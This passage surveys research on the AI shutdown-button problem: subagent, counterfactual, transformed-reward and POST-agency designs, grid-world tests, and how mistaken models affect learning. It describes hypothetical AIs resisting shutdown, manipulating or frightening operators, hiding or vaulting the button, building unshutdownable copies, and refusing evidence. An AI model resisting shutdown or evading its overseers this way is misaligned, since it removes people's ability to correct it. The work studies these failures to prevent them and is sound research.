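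In the comments, readers disagreed about which part of the design treats the button as exogenous. Some described each subagent as badly mistaken about the chance of a press, and worried that the mistake would distort its other beliefs. A reply said that do() is in the planning machinery, so the subagents can still predict the button correctly. It compared them to ordinary causal agents, which also act on a model they have altered by intervention. Bargaining power serves the same function as q in this design. Another comment noted that the probability the whole AI seems to assign to a press would mostly reflect which subagent had more power.

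The proposal has several gaps, most of which Wentworth and Lorell list themselves. The subagents must agree with each other, and with the human operators, on what counts as pressing the button. One of them might break out and act alone instead of negotiating. The AI has no reason to keep the button working or to protect the operators, so it might kill them as a side effect. If the default is to do nothing, which seems safe, and no alternative scores higher under U_S, subagent 2 will veto every alternative.

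Commenters raised two more problems with the vetoes. Each subagent could threaten to block everything unless it got a larger share of control. Subagent 2 might also block investments. Suppose one action yields −1 now and 10 in every later step, while the default always yields 0. A subagent that plans on a shutdown in the next step would count only the −1. The reply was that this depends on U_S, which need not count losses the way U_N does.

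### Setting the human's intention

A pseudonymous writer, tailcalled, moves the intervention back a step, from the button to the person who might press it. In *Stop button*, the subscript s marks the value a variable would have if a human tried to press the button, and f the value it would have if no human tried. Let V be the utility of the AI's normal task, and let B be 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts off, and 0 otherwise. The basic idea is to choose the policy that maximizes

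B_s + V_f.

The exogeneity is in the utility function, which refers to two counterfactual cases and fixes whether people try to press the button in each. The AI therefore gains nothing by scaring people into trying. Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's AI, this one has a reason to keep the button working, since B_s would fall to 0 if it cut the wires.

A critic objected that nobody fixes people's intentions in the real world. When frightened humans try to stop the AI, it might reason that their wish has ordinary causes, conclude that neither counterfactual case applies, and lock the doors. tailcalled replied that the AI learns its policy in simulations that impose one intention or the other, regardless of what the AI has already done. An AI that built a fortress would score badly whenever the simulation made people try to stop it, so it would learn not to build one.

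The critic answered that this training guarantees little once the AI operates in a world without such interventions, and that a capable AI might notice the difference. Later, tailcalled accepted that relying directly on counterfactuals takes the AI too far from real situations, and proposed a mixed version. The original formula also lets the AI build a copy with no button. Tailcalled considers this problem outside the proposal's scope.

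### A formal comparison

By 2023, researchers had several designs but no common test for them. Carey and Everitt offered one based on how the agent behaves and what happens to the human. An agent passes if it meets three requirements. It must be *obedient*, meaning that it would shut down if the human asked. It must ensure that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. Finally, so that it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, it must be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level.

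Causal indifference did better than utility indifference on this test. Carey and Everitt showed that an agent under causal indifference would obey any request, provided that some obedient policy existed. For utility indifference, they could show only that the agent obeys requests that actually arise, and they had to assume that its first action would leave it able to obey. Both results also assume that an agent with no interest in influencing the request will leave the human vigilant.

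One example shows how this assumption can fail. A human is equally likely to want the AI shut down or left running. The AI can increase its normal reward by manipulating the human, who may then fail to ask for shutdown even when it would be better. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human, whose expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down. Treating the request as exogenous removes one motive for manipulation, but an agent may have others.

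Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes reward subject to all three requirements, so it passes their test by construction. But to apply it directly, the designers would need to know the human's true utility function. If they knew that, they could build an agent to maximize it and would need a button much less. Carey and Everitt also examine an agent that learns what the human wants, but this agent can fail if it starts with the wrong model.

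### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

Elliott Thornley has proposed that agents should decide as though nothing they do could affect how long they will keep acting, so they treat that length of time as exogenous when they plan. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent's choices may depend heavily on what would follow very unlikely events, so it may perform badly or resist shutdown. Hudson also says that no earlier work specified goals that were both open to correction and competitive with ordinary ones, which seems to conflict with Holtman's claim.

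Hudson's solution starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse. Each action includes a choice between refusing updates (i = 0) and accepting them (i = 1), where an update is a change of goal or a shutdown. Let Q(s, a₀) be the total future reward that the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in state s and refuses. The transformed reward is

R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1],

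where δ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, though the forecast inside it covers the whole future.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the button is worth −1, and the humans will certainly press the button if they can. Let δ be 0.5.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
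| Work and accept | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the button and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The original goal favors working and refusing. Unplugging wastes effort, because refusing takes none. The transformed goal favors the same work but adds the bonus for accepting, so the agent works until the humans shut it down. It gets the bonus whether or not they send an update, so it has no reason to provoke one. The reward treats the button as exogenous by scoring each action on a forecast of what would happen if no update could take effect. The agent's beliefs about the button can remain accurate.

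Hudson proves that the transformed agent takes the same basic actions as the original until an update arrives, provided that the world responds to the agent's actions and not its goal. In an extended version, agents can also refuse updates to any agents they create, and they lose reward for creating ones that would not accept correction. This requires defining which actions count as creating an agent. The method also does not deter an agent from blocking updates if it can do so without losing reward. Hudson therefore advises designing the button so that disrupting it reduces the agent's reward.

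Hudson tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down, one representing a proper shutdown command and the other an improper one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and could also refuse the proper command. It was supposed to disable only the improper tile and accept the proper command if it came.

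Over 64 training runs that started with both tiles active, agents with the transformed reward accepted shutdown 89% of the time, close to the maximum of about 90%. Ordinary agents accepted it 6% of the time, and agents that received a large reward for shutting down accepted it 9% of the time. Agents that could not refuse avoided shutdown by disabling the proper tile in 62.5% of runs. When no proper command could arrive, agents with the transformed reward always reached the goal, so accepting correction had not made them worse at the task.

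In the other experiment, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Hudson wanted agents to ignore the supervision while picking and then accept the update. The table shows how often each kind of agent accepted an update in test worlds with different amounts of fruit.

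| Agent | 60% of tiles with fruit | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Large reward for updating | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| Transformed reward | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents, and they also picked fewer ripe fruits. The large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but agents trained with it often passed up a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one. Hudson lists tests on large language models as a next step, and warns that even an agent that accepts every update may do permanent damage before one arrives.

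## Whether such shutdown designs refuse evidence about the button

Designers make a shutdown button exogenous by cutting it off from its causes in the agent's planning model. This removes the agent's motive to influence those causes, but it also affects what the agent can learn from them. A press usually has precursors, which are earlier events that make it more likely. For example, lightning may strike the machine, or the machine may start making far too many paperclips, leading someone to reach for the button several steps before pressing it.

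A reader who commented on Taylor and Olah's rule wanted an AI that would respond to signs that the button was about to be pressed, without trying to influence the button. If people seemed about to shut the AI down, it would conclude that its goal was probably wrong and start shutting down safely before it did more damage. The reader used an example with a coin to show that the rule does not produce such an AI.

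### A coin that decides the button

Suppose someone will press the button if and only if a fair coin lands heads. The agent sees how the coin lands, makes either a paperclip or a staple, and only then learns whether the button was pressed. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and any other outcome is worth nothing. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails has a true expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. Always making paperclips has a true expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

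The agent's planning model assigns the correct probability of 0.5 to a press, but it sets the button by intervention, which cuts the arrow from the coin. The coin and the button are then independent, so each of their four combinations has probability 0.25. An agent that responds to the coin earns 3 when heads comes with a press, 2 when tails comes without one, and nothing in the other two combinations, which cannot actually happen. Its score is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. An agent that always makes paperclips earns 3 whenever there is a press, so its score is still 1.5.

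| Policy | Real value | Value in the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 0 | 1.25 |

The agent therefore makes a paperclip whatever the coin shows. Its planning model assigns the same value to the best policy and the worst one, which never earns anything. If paperclips and staples were worth the same, all four policies would tie, so the agent might respond to the coin correctly but would have no reason to.

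An agent that ignores the coin does not necessarily refuse to look at it. If the agent expects its later self to plan in the same way, it knows that it will make a paperclip whatever the coin shows, so it is indifferent to seeing the coin. But if it expects its later self to update in the ordinary way and respond to the coin, its planning model implies that its payoff will fall from 1.5 to 1.25, so it would give up as much as 0.25 to prevent the update. Preventing the update would actually lower its expected payoff from 2.5 to 1.5, on top of whatever it gave up. The agent could forecast this loss correctly with its predictive model, but it does not use that model to compare its actions.

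### Why an agent that reacts to precursors is unstable

The same reader reported that Taylor knew of a version that does react to precursors but is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would want to replace it. The coin example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent updates its probability of a press after each observation, then holds that probability fixed while it compares acts. It sets the probability to 1 and makes a paperclip after heads, or sets it to 0 and makes a staple after tails. It earns the full 2.5 and still has no reason to influence the button, because at each step it treats the latest probability as beyond its control.

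Before the toss, however, the agent has only its initial probability of 0.5, which it holds fixed for both sides of the coin. It therefore values its own future behavior at 1.25. It would rather become an agent that always makes paperclips, and would give up 0.25 to stop itself from updating.

Designers could instead keep the arrow from the coin to the button and cut only the arrows that start from the agent's own acts. That would work here because the agent cannot affect the coin, so it would value responding at 2.5 both before and after the toss. But an agent can affect most precursors of a press. It can hold back a reaching hand, and it decides how many paperclips to make. If its planning model kept the arrow from the hand to the button, the agent would see holding back the hand as a way to prevent a press. To remove that motive, the designers would have to cut this arrow too, and the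 agent could then no longer treat the hand as a warning of a press.

### Forecasts of a press and readings of the button

The agent still treats a reading of the button as evidence of the button's state, because an intervention cuts the arrows that lead into the button but not those that lead out of it, for example to a sensor. In the coin example, an agent that could see the button before choosing would make a paperclip after a press and a staple otherwise. Its planning model correctly assigns this policy a value of 2.5, so the agent would give up to 1.0 of that value for the reading. Yet it would also give up value to stop its later self from responding to the coin, although the coin and the button provide exactly the same information.

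The AI in *stop buttons and causal graphs*, which ignores a hand moving toward the button, behaves this way. Its planning model fixes the probability of a press at 50%, so it will accept a small loss to find out whether the button is down, or to repair a broken circuit breaker that stops the button from working. An AI that planned on no press would consider the repair a waste of time.

The two subagents in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also want an accurate reading of the button. Subagent 1 plans as if the button will stay unpressed, and has given up all its influence over what happens if it is pressed. Subagent 1 can only lose if the sensor might report a press that never happened, and subagent 2 can only lose if the sensor might miss a press. A sensor stuck on "unpressed" would suit subagent 1, but subagent 2 would veto it. According to a reply in the comments, the AI would therefore interfere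 with the signal only to make it more accurate.

That reply assumes the designers apply the intervention to the button. A commenter considered applying it to the signal instead. Each subagent would then plan as if the signal it wanted would arrive, whatever happened to the wire. When the AI copied itself, it would leave out the parts that carry the signal, so the button would have no effect on the copies.

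Even with the intervention in the right place, wanting an accurate reading could lead the AI to keep people from using the button. Another commenter pointed out that people can cut the wires or stand between the button and the camera. Both subagents are concerned that people might hide the button's state, so they might agree to lock it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could reach it. The vault would stop people from pressing the button even though the AI had no motive to prevent that. How much effort the AI put into securing the button would depend on how likely it thought people were to obstruct the reading.

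### Bets that exploit the planning model

An agent that plans around a fixed chance of a press can also lose money to anyone who knows the real chance. Suppose an agent that uses causal indifference gives a press a fixed weight of 0.2, the real chance is 0.95, and the agent values money equally whether or not there is a press. A stranger offers it a ticket that pays 1 if nobody presses the button. The agent will pay 0.80 for the ticket, but the expected payout is 0.05, so it loses 0.75 on average, even if its predictive model has the correct chance.

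Taylor and Olah's rule avoids this loss by using the real chance of a press as the weight. But an agent that follows it still plans as if the button's position were unrelated to whether anyone pushes it. This mistake causes the bad bets in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Suppose someone will push the button with probability 0.95, and the button goes down if and only if it is pushed. A ticket that pays 1 if someone pushes the button and it stays up is worthless. With a weight of 0.8 on an unpressed button, the agent values this ticket at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With the correct weight of 0.05, the agent still values the ticket at 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

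A note added to *stop buttons and causal graphs* calls the design obsolete because it makes the wrong side bets. Taylor raised the same objection to Wentworth and Lorell's AI. Wentworth replied that the objection was not necessarily fatal, because an AI that accepts correction will probably be inefficient in some ways. But Wentworth wanted to avoid this inefficiency if possible, and knew of no argument that it was necessary. Another commenter thought a solution to the shutdown problem should not make an agent less capable by having it act on false beliefs.

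The first fix Wentworth would try is adding a third subagent. It would not care what the AI does and would only try to make money on the AI's internal betting market, using the original model without any intervention. If the other two subagents together priced a button press at 0.2 and the real chance was higher, the third would buy bets on a press until the price came close to the real chance. Outsiders could then no longer profit from the AI's mistake.

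Wentworth did not know whether this subagent would lead the AI to influence the button, and had no good argument either way. The subagent's winnings would depend on the button, and its model, unlike those of the other two subagents, would include ways the AI's actions could cause or prevent a press.

### Testing whether people still respond

Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, argued that tailcalled's design in *Stop button* might make an AI seek evidence in a harmful way. The AI learns from two kinds of simulation. It should shut down in those that make people try to stop it, and pursue its task in those that keep people from trying. It therefore has a strong reason to find out which kind it is in, and its only evidence is what people do.

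Soares suggested that the AI could frighten people to find out whether something was holding them back from shutting it down. Frightened people would normally try to shut it down, so if they didn't, something must be holding them back, and the AI could safely get on with its task.

tailcalled replied that the AI would have no reason to think this test would work. In the simulations, nothing it does affects whether people want to stop it, so it would learn to treat any match between its behavior and their wishes as a coincidence. It would watch people closely, perhaps invasively, and keep the button within their reach, because anyone who wants to press a button and can do so will press it.

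Soares doubted that a capable AI would learn this lesson. Its other knowledge would suggest that people respond to what happens to them, so it would suspect that some outside force was controlling people during training. Soares also considered a version in which the intervention starts at an unknown time. The AI would then have a reason to keep some people as test subjects and check whether their wishes still depended on its actions. It would defend itself against shutdown until that dependence ended. In the real world, nobody controls people's wishes, so it would defend itself indefinitely.

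tailcalled proposed that the shutdown case should include every sequence of interventions in which someone eventually tries to press the button. tailcalled also argued that the AI would shut down soon after a real attempt, before it had seen much that differed from its training. Soares thought this version was open to a similar test, and suggested a simpler one. The AI would be certain that people's desire to shut it down varied over time in a way that its behavior could not affect, and it should shut down if that desire ever passed a threshold.

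Soares could not immediately find a flaw in how this AI would reason, and considered that progress, but still did not believe that training on altered simulations would produce such an AI. The AI would also lose bets about whether people would want to shut it down once it started acting frighteningly. tailcalled added that such bets could be dangerous too. If someone offered the AI $100,000 for doing something very unsafe without being shut down, it would accept, because it would not expect its behavior to make a shutdown more likely.

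### Preferences that ignore the time of shutdown

The designs discussed so far change the probabilities an agent plans with, or have it learn in altered simulations. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes changing the agent's preferences, by training it to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A *trajectory* is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown.

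Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A customer might choose randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, whose utilities must differ.

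With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that such an agent never gives anything up just to move probability from one length to another. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips could give one up to make early shutdown less likely, but it doesn't.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
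| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it allows it.

This agent needs no false belief about the button. It can know that resisting would cut the chance of early shutdown from 0.9 to 0.1, but it gives that change no weight. Thornley counts this as an advantage, since a false belief might be hard to instill and the agent might later discover the truth. A false belief might also corrupt the agent's other beliefs. For example, an agent certain that it could not be shut down might invent new laws of physics to explain why.

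The agent can forecast accurately, but its choices ignore how likely each length is. Under a few more conditions, it values an option by a weighted sum of the option's expected utilities at each length, with weights that the designers can fix in training. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance that it will still be running is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more at either length. Thornley replies that the agent would at least let people shut it down, and they could then retrain it to dislike illegal acts. The betting objection also still applies. If the designers gave late shutdown a weight of 0.8, the agent would pay 0.80 for a ticket that paid 1 after a late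 shutdown, even if it knew that the chance of late shutdown was 0.05.

Thornley's agent can also turn down free evidence. It violates the independence axiom, and Wakker argued that any agent that violates it will decline free information in some choice. One of Thornley's examples can illustrate this. A fair coin is tossed, and the agent gets whichever of two options it has chosen if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent makes one paperclip and is certain to shut down late.

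| Option on heads | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

If the agent sees heads before choosing, it takes X, which is as good as Y for early shutdown and better for late shutdown. If it chooses before seeing the coin, it must allow for tails, which also leads to late shutdown. With X, its average after a late shutdown is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 = 1.83, because most late shutdowns follow tails. With Y, the average is (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 = 2.78, so the agent chooses Y. If it gives early and late shutdown equal weight, it would give up as much as (2.78 − 1.83) / 2 = 0.47 to avoid seeing the coin before it chooses. By staying ignorant, it chooses an option that makes early shutdown less likely and that it would reject if it had seen heads.

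Thornley discusses a similar problem, in which an agent could build a robot that will resist shutdown on the agent's behalf if a coin toss has a favorable result. In one case, the robot raises the agent's average payoff after a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. If building the robot costs $1, the average falls to $2.33, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such costs to prevent most attempts, and expects the rest to be open enough for people to notice.

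Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train these preferences. Simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins of different values. In one grid, each run ended after four steps, or after eight if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers grouped the runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for any length an agent had already chosen too often in that series. For example, after four short runs in a row, a coin in another short run earned 0.9² = 0.81 times its usual reward, and a coin in a long run 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 times. The agents could not tell earlier runs from later ones, so their best policy was to choose the length at random and then collect the most valuable coins they could in that time.

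Over 131,072 runs, the agents learned to vary the length of their runs unpredictably and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose. They did not need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively. But in these grids, the agents' choices determined the exact length of each run. The argument that these agents would stay neutral about choices that only change the probability of shutdown, such as whether to resist it, depends on Thornley's proofs.

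## What learning is worth when the agent's model is wrong

The designers of a shutdown button may deliberately make an agent's planning model wrong while leaving its predictive model accurate. An agent can also be wrong by accident, in both models at once. The value of observing evidence then depends on whether it is calculated with the agent's probabilities or the true ones. Good's theorem uses the agent's, and shows that an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions never expects free evidence to hurt it. An observer who knows the true probabilities could predict what the agent will do with and without the evidence, and use those probabilities to compare its average payoffs. The theorem doesn't rule out a lower average payoff with the evidence.

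### A matching game

Suppose an agent guesses in each round whether a variable X will be 1 or 0, and then sees X. It earns 1 for correctly guessing 1, 0.5 for correctly guessing 0, and nothing for a wrong guess. It treats X as exogenous. It is certain that, whatever it guesses, X has a fixed chance of being 1, which is either 0.2 or 0.8. It starts out thinking these two values are equally likely.

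If the chance of a 1 is p, guessing 1 is worth p and guessing 0 is worth 0.5 × (1 − p), so 1 is the better guess whenever p is above one third. Each 1 the agent sees multiplies the odds that the chance is 0.8 by four, and each 0 divides them by four. Starting from even odds, the agent therefore guesses 1 unless it has seen more 0s than 1s.

According to its own model, the agent has good reason to keep observing. If it learned nothing, it would always guess 1 and expect a reward of 0.5 per round, whereas if it knew the true chance, it would expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

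Now suppose that the guess does affect X, and that X matches it 80% of the time. Always guessing 1 would earn 0.8 a round. But if 0s get ahead early on, the agent switches to guessing 0, and X then comes up 0 in 80% of rounds, as the agent would expect if the chance of a 1 were 0.2. It sees no point in testing the other guess, because it thinks it would see the same values of X either way. With probability 0.2 it ends up guessing 0 forever, for 0.4 a round. Its expected long-run earnings are 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 a round, less than the 0.8 it would earn by ignoring everything it saw.

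If X matches the guess only 20% of the time, the agent never settles on one guess. Guessing 1 produces mostly 0s, so it switches to 0, and guessing 0 produces mostly 1s, so it switches back. It spends half its rounds on each guess, averaging 0.2 a round when it guesses 1 and 0.1 when it guesses 0, or 0.15 overall. An agent whose belief was frozen at 0.8 would guess 1 every time and average 0.2. Learning lowers the agent's average by 0.05 a round, but the agent keeps looking because it never assigns a negative value to a look.

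Learning can do harm even if the agent is right that it has no influence on X. Suppose X is 1 with a fixed chance of 0.45, a value the agent has ruled out. Always guessing 1 would earn 0.45 on average. But in the long run the agent sees slightly more 0s than 1s, becomes convinced that the chance is 0.2, and guesses 0, which earns an average of 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275.

### Where mistaken learning ends

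Fudenberg and colleagues, who coined the term "causation neglect" for an agent's failure to notice its own influence, prove general results about where learning with a wrong model can end. They measure how badly a hypothesis p fits the results of an act a by

−Σ_y p*ₐ(y) log pₐ(y),

where p*ₐ(y) is the true probability of outcome y under that act and pₐ(y) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. An agent that keeps repeating an act comes to believe in whichever of its hypotheses have the lowest score for that act. These may all be false.

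An act is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the act's results. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent, however patient, can settle only on a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, which meets a stricter condition. For each best-fitting hypothesis, the act must be optimal under some belief confined to that hypothesis and any others that predict the same results from the act.

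The stricter test matters when two hypotheses fit the data equally well. Suppose a monopolist can charge any whole price from 3 to 7. The most that each customer will pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but she thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. She would expect 37.5% to buy under the lower range and 62.5% under the higher one, so both are equally far from the truth. But 5 is the best price only under the higher range. Eventually a run of customers who don't buy will convince her of the lower range and she will cut the price, so she never settles on one price.

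An act is uniformly strict if it is the only optimal act under every belief about its best-fitting hypotheses. An agent that believes outcomes are exogenous has some chance of settling on any such act, as long as its initial beliefs give every hypothesis on its list some weight. It treats each outcome as evidence about all its acts, so some possible run of outcomes would persuade it to try the act, and it may then never see enough evidence to switch. Other agents may never try such an act. For example, a central bank that is nearly sure that pegging its currency would bring a speculative attack may never peg it, and so never find out that the risk is low.

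In the matching game with 80% matches, both guesses are uniformly strict equilibria, so the agent can end up with either, whatever odds it starts from. With 20% matches, making either guess leads the agent to favor the other, so neither is an equilibrium, and the general theorem rules out the agent settling on one.

Fudenberg and colleagues also describe a firm that makes 1 or 2 units and earns its output times (4.5 − total output). A rival sees the firm's output and then makes 1 or 2 units itself. It makes 2 with probability 2/3 if the firm made 1, and with probability 1/3 if the firm made 2. On average, the firm earns 2 × (2.5 − 4/3) = 2.33 from making 2 units and 3.5 − 5/3 = 1.83 from making 1. But the firm thinks the rival chooses without seeing its output. If the firm makes 1 unit for long enough, it concludes that the rival usually makes 2 regardless, and calculates that making 2 itself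 would earn only 2 × (2.5 − 5/3) = 1.67. It may therefore keep making 1 unit forever.

Patience can make a misspecified agent worse off. In their paper on the seller with two false demand curves, Fudenberg and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient seller, unlike an impatient one, never settles on the middle price. She thinks finding out which curve is right is worth some lost profit, so she keeps switching between the high and low prices. True profit, in the paper's units, is −0.3 at the middle price and −1.3 at either of the others, so she earns less than an impatient seller who settles on the middle price.

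### How an agent could discover its influence

After 100 rounds of the game with 20% matches, the agent will have seen about fifty 1s. Its two hypotheses predict about 20 or about 80, with a standard deviation of 4, so the record is 7.5 standard deviations from both predictions. A statistician would reject the model, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. The record is equally improbable under both, so the odds stay even. In a footnote about their patient seller, Fudenberg and colleagues point out that her cycling is possible under either curve, so it need not lead a Bayesian to give up her model. They add that their analysis might describe what a less strict Bayesian does before she tests the model and rejects it.

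A test of this kind would not help the agent that has settled on guessing 0 in the game with 80% matches, because about a fifth of its recent outcomes are 1s, as it expects.

An outcome that is impossible under an agent's model can force the agent to change the model. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives an agent a reserve set of beliefs for each such outcome. The agent adopts these beliefs if the outcome occurs, but never plans for it. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He hasn't considered that people might breed them, so he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People do breed them, the snakes escape, the cobra population grows, and his payoff is −5. This payoff is impossible under his model, so he abandons the model and withdraws the bounty.

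Their other example is an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun will not rise without it. This is the reverse of causation neglect, since they think they influence a variable that is really exogenous. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they don't. Skipping it once would prove them wrong, but they never skip it, so every sunrise fits their model. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's act is optimal given its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs.

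Reserve beliefs would not help in the matching game, because both of the agent's hypotheses allow any sequence of 1s and 0s, so nothing it sees can surprise it. Halpern and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent thinks one of two acts succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever act the agent tries for long enough looks like the worse one, so it switches between them forever.

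An agent may also suspect that it is missing something without knowing what. It can then give each act some chance ξ of producing a surprise, and guess that a surprise would be worth v*. The value of the act is ξv* plus (1 − ξ) times its value under the agent's current beliefs. Suppose the tribe counts each day's payoff at 90% of the day before's, and expects no surprises from the ritual. Performing it forever is worth 90, and skipping it once is worth 81 if the sun then fails to rise, as the tribe predicts. If the tribe gives skipping a 10% chance of a surprise, it will skip only if 0.1v* + 0.9 × 81 is more than 90. This requires v* to be above 171, so a tribe that is content with what it has is unlikely to try the experiment.

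The matching agent could do better if it started with a little weight on a hypothesis on which its guesses matter. Suppose it gives 1% to the hypothesis that X matches its guess 20% of the time. If that is true, its switching between guesses provides the evidence it needs, and after about 11 rounds on average it will think the hypothesis as likely as not. Suppose instead that X matches its guess 80% of the time, and the agent gives 1% to that hypothesis but has settled on guessing 0. Further rounds won't raise the 1%, because the hypothesis makes the same prediction as a fixed chance of 0.2. The agent has to guess 1 to tell them apart. The hypothesis gives it a reason to do so, because a few losing guesses might reveal a way to earn 0.8, but it will try only if it is patient enough. A Bayesian agent therefore needs both a hypothesis on which its acts matter and some variation in its acts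 to discover that a variable is not exogenous.

### Agents that doubt their own updating

Learning harms the matching agent without its knowledge. An agent can also fear that learning will harm it when it won't. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will condition on what it sees. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that hardly anyone should be certain of this, since people commit well-known fallacies and any physical reasoner can malfunction. Neth thinks even an agent that will in fact always condition correctly should give some probability to failing.

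In Neth's example, a fair coin will be tossed twice, and Ann can bet on either side for the second toss or decline to bet. A bet wins $1 or loses $2. She may see the first toss before she decides. The tosses are independent, so if she conditions on what she sees, she will decline either way. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy instead. She would then become 90% confident of tails after seeing heads, or the reverse, and bet accordingly. By her current probabilities that bet is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, so seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2 dollars. She should choose not to see it, even if ε is tiny.

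The first toss is useless to Ann in the original example, so Neth adds one in which it is informative. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after seeing one head Ann should assign a probability of 2/3 to another. She can make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or a wild one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditions, she will make the modest bet on whichever side came up, which is worth $1/3. If she overreacts and assigns that side 95%, she will make the wild bet on it, which is worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $10 = −$2. (Neth uses 90%, but at that probability the two bets have equal expected value.) If ε is the probability that she overreacts, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, and she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7.

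Neth proves that if an agent has any positive chance of failing to condition on evidence, there is some decision in which she would rather not see free evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for some claim, but she might mistakenly move to 0.6 after seeing it. She is offered a bet that wins $9 if the claim is true and loses $11 if it is false. The bet is worth −$1 at 0.5 and $1 at 0.6, so she will take it only if she makes the mistake, and seeing the evidence can only hurt her. The proof assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is really best. This might not hold if her departures from Bayes' rule came from good hunches, in which case they might help her.

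A defender of Good could say that Ann has only found a reason to distrust an irrational future self. Neth replies that Ann is rational now, and that if all her friends have committed the fallacy, good reasoning requires her to take that into account. Neth also thinks this kind of self-distrust explains some ordinary behavior, such as grading essays without seeing the names, better than the idea that people don't maximize expected utility. But Ann, like the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem, would have no reason to refuse to look if she could bind herself to bet as she now thinks best.

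Doubts of this kind would not help the matching agent, because it conditions on its evidence correctly. Its problem comes from the hypotheses it started with.

### Looks that mislead predictably

Even an agent that is certain it will condition on what it learns can foresee a loss from looking if its possible findings overlap. In Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock example, a glance leaves open only the true number and its two neighbors. Both neighbors are odd if the true number is even, and even if it is odd, so the agent knows that after looking it would pay 60 cents for whichever $1 bet, on "odd" or "even", is sure to lose. It would therefore pay up to 60 cents not to look.

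Ahmed and Salow answer several objections to the case, including the objection that nobody can act on evidence without knowing what it is. They reply with an old story about a dog that comes to a fork with three paths, smells no quarry on two of them, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without knowing that it has one. They also alter the case so that the agent does know which bet she will prefer. If she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, enough to identify it exactly, she will always come away from the clock preferring the bet on "odd". Looking is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 cents.

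Another objection is that a glance would leave her most confident of the middle number. If she gave it 0.8 and each neighbor 0.1, she would make the right bet and gain by looking. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but show that the problem returns, with suitably priced bets, whenever she gives each neighbor more than 0.25. At 0.3 each, for example, she would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and so take the losing bet at 55 cents.

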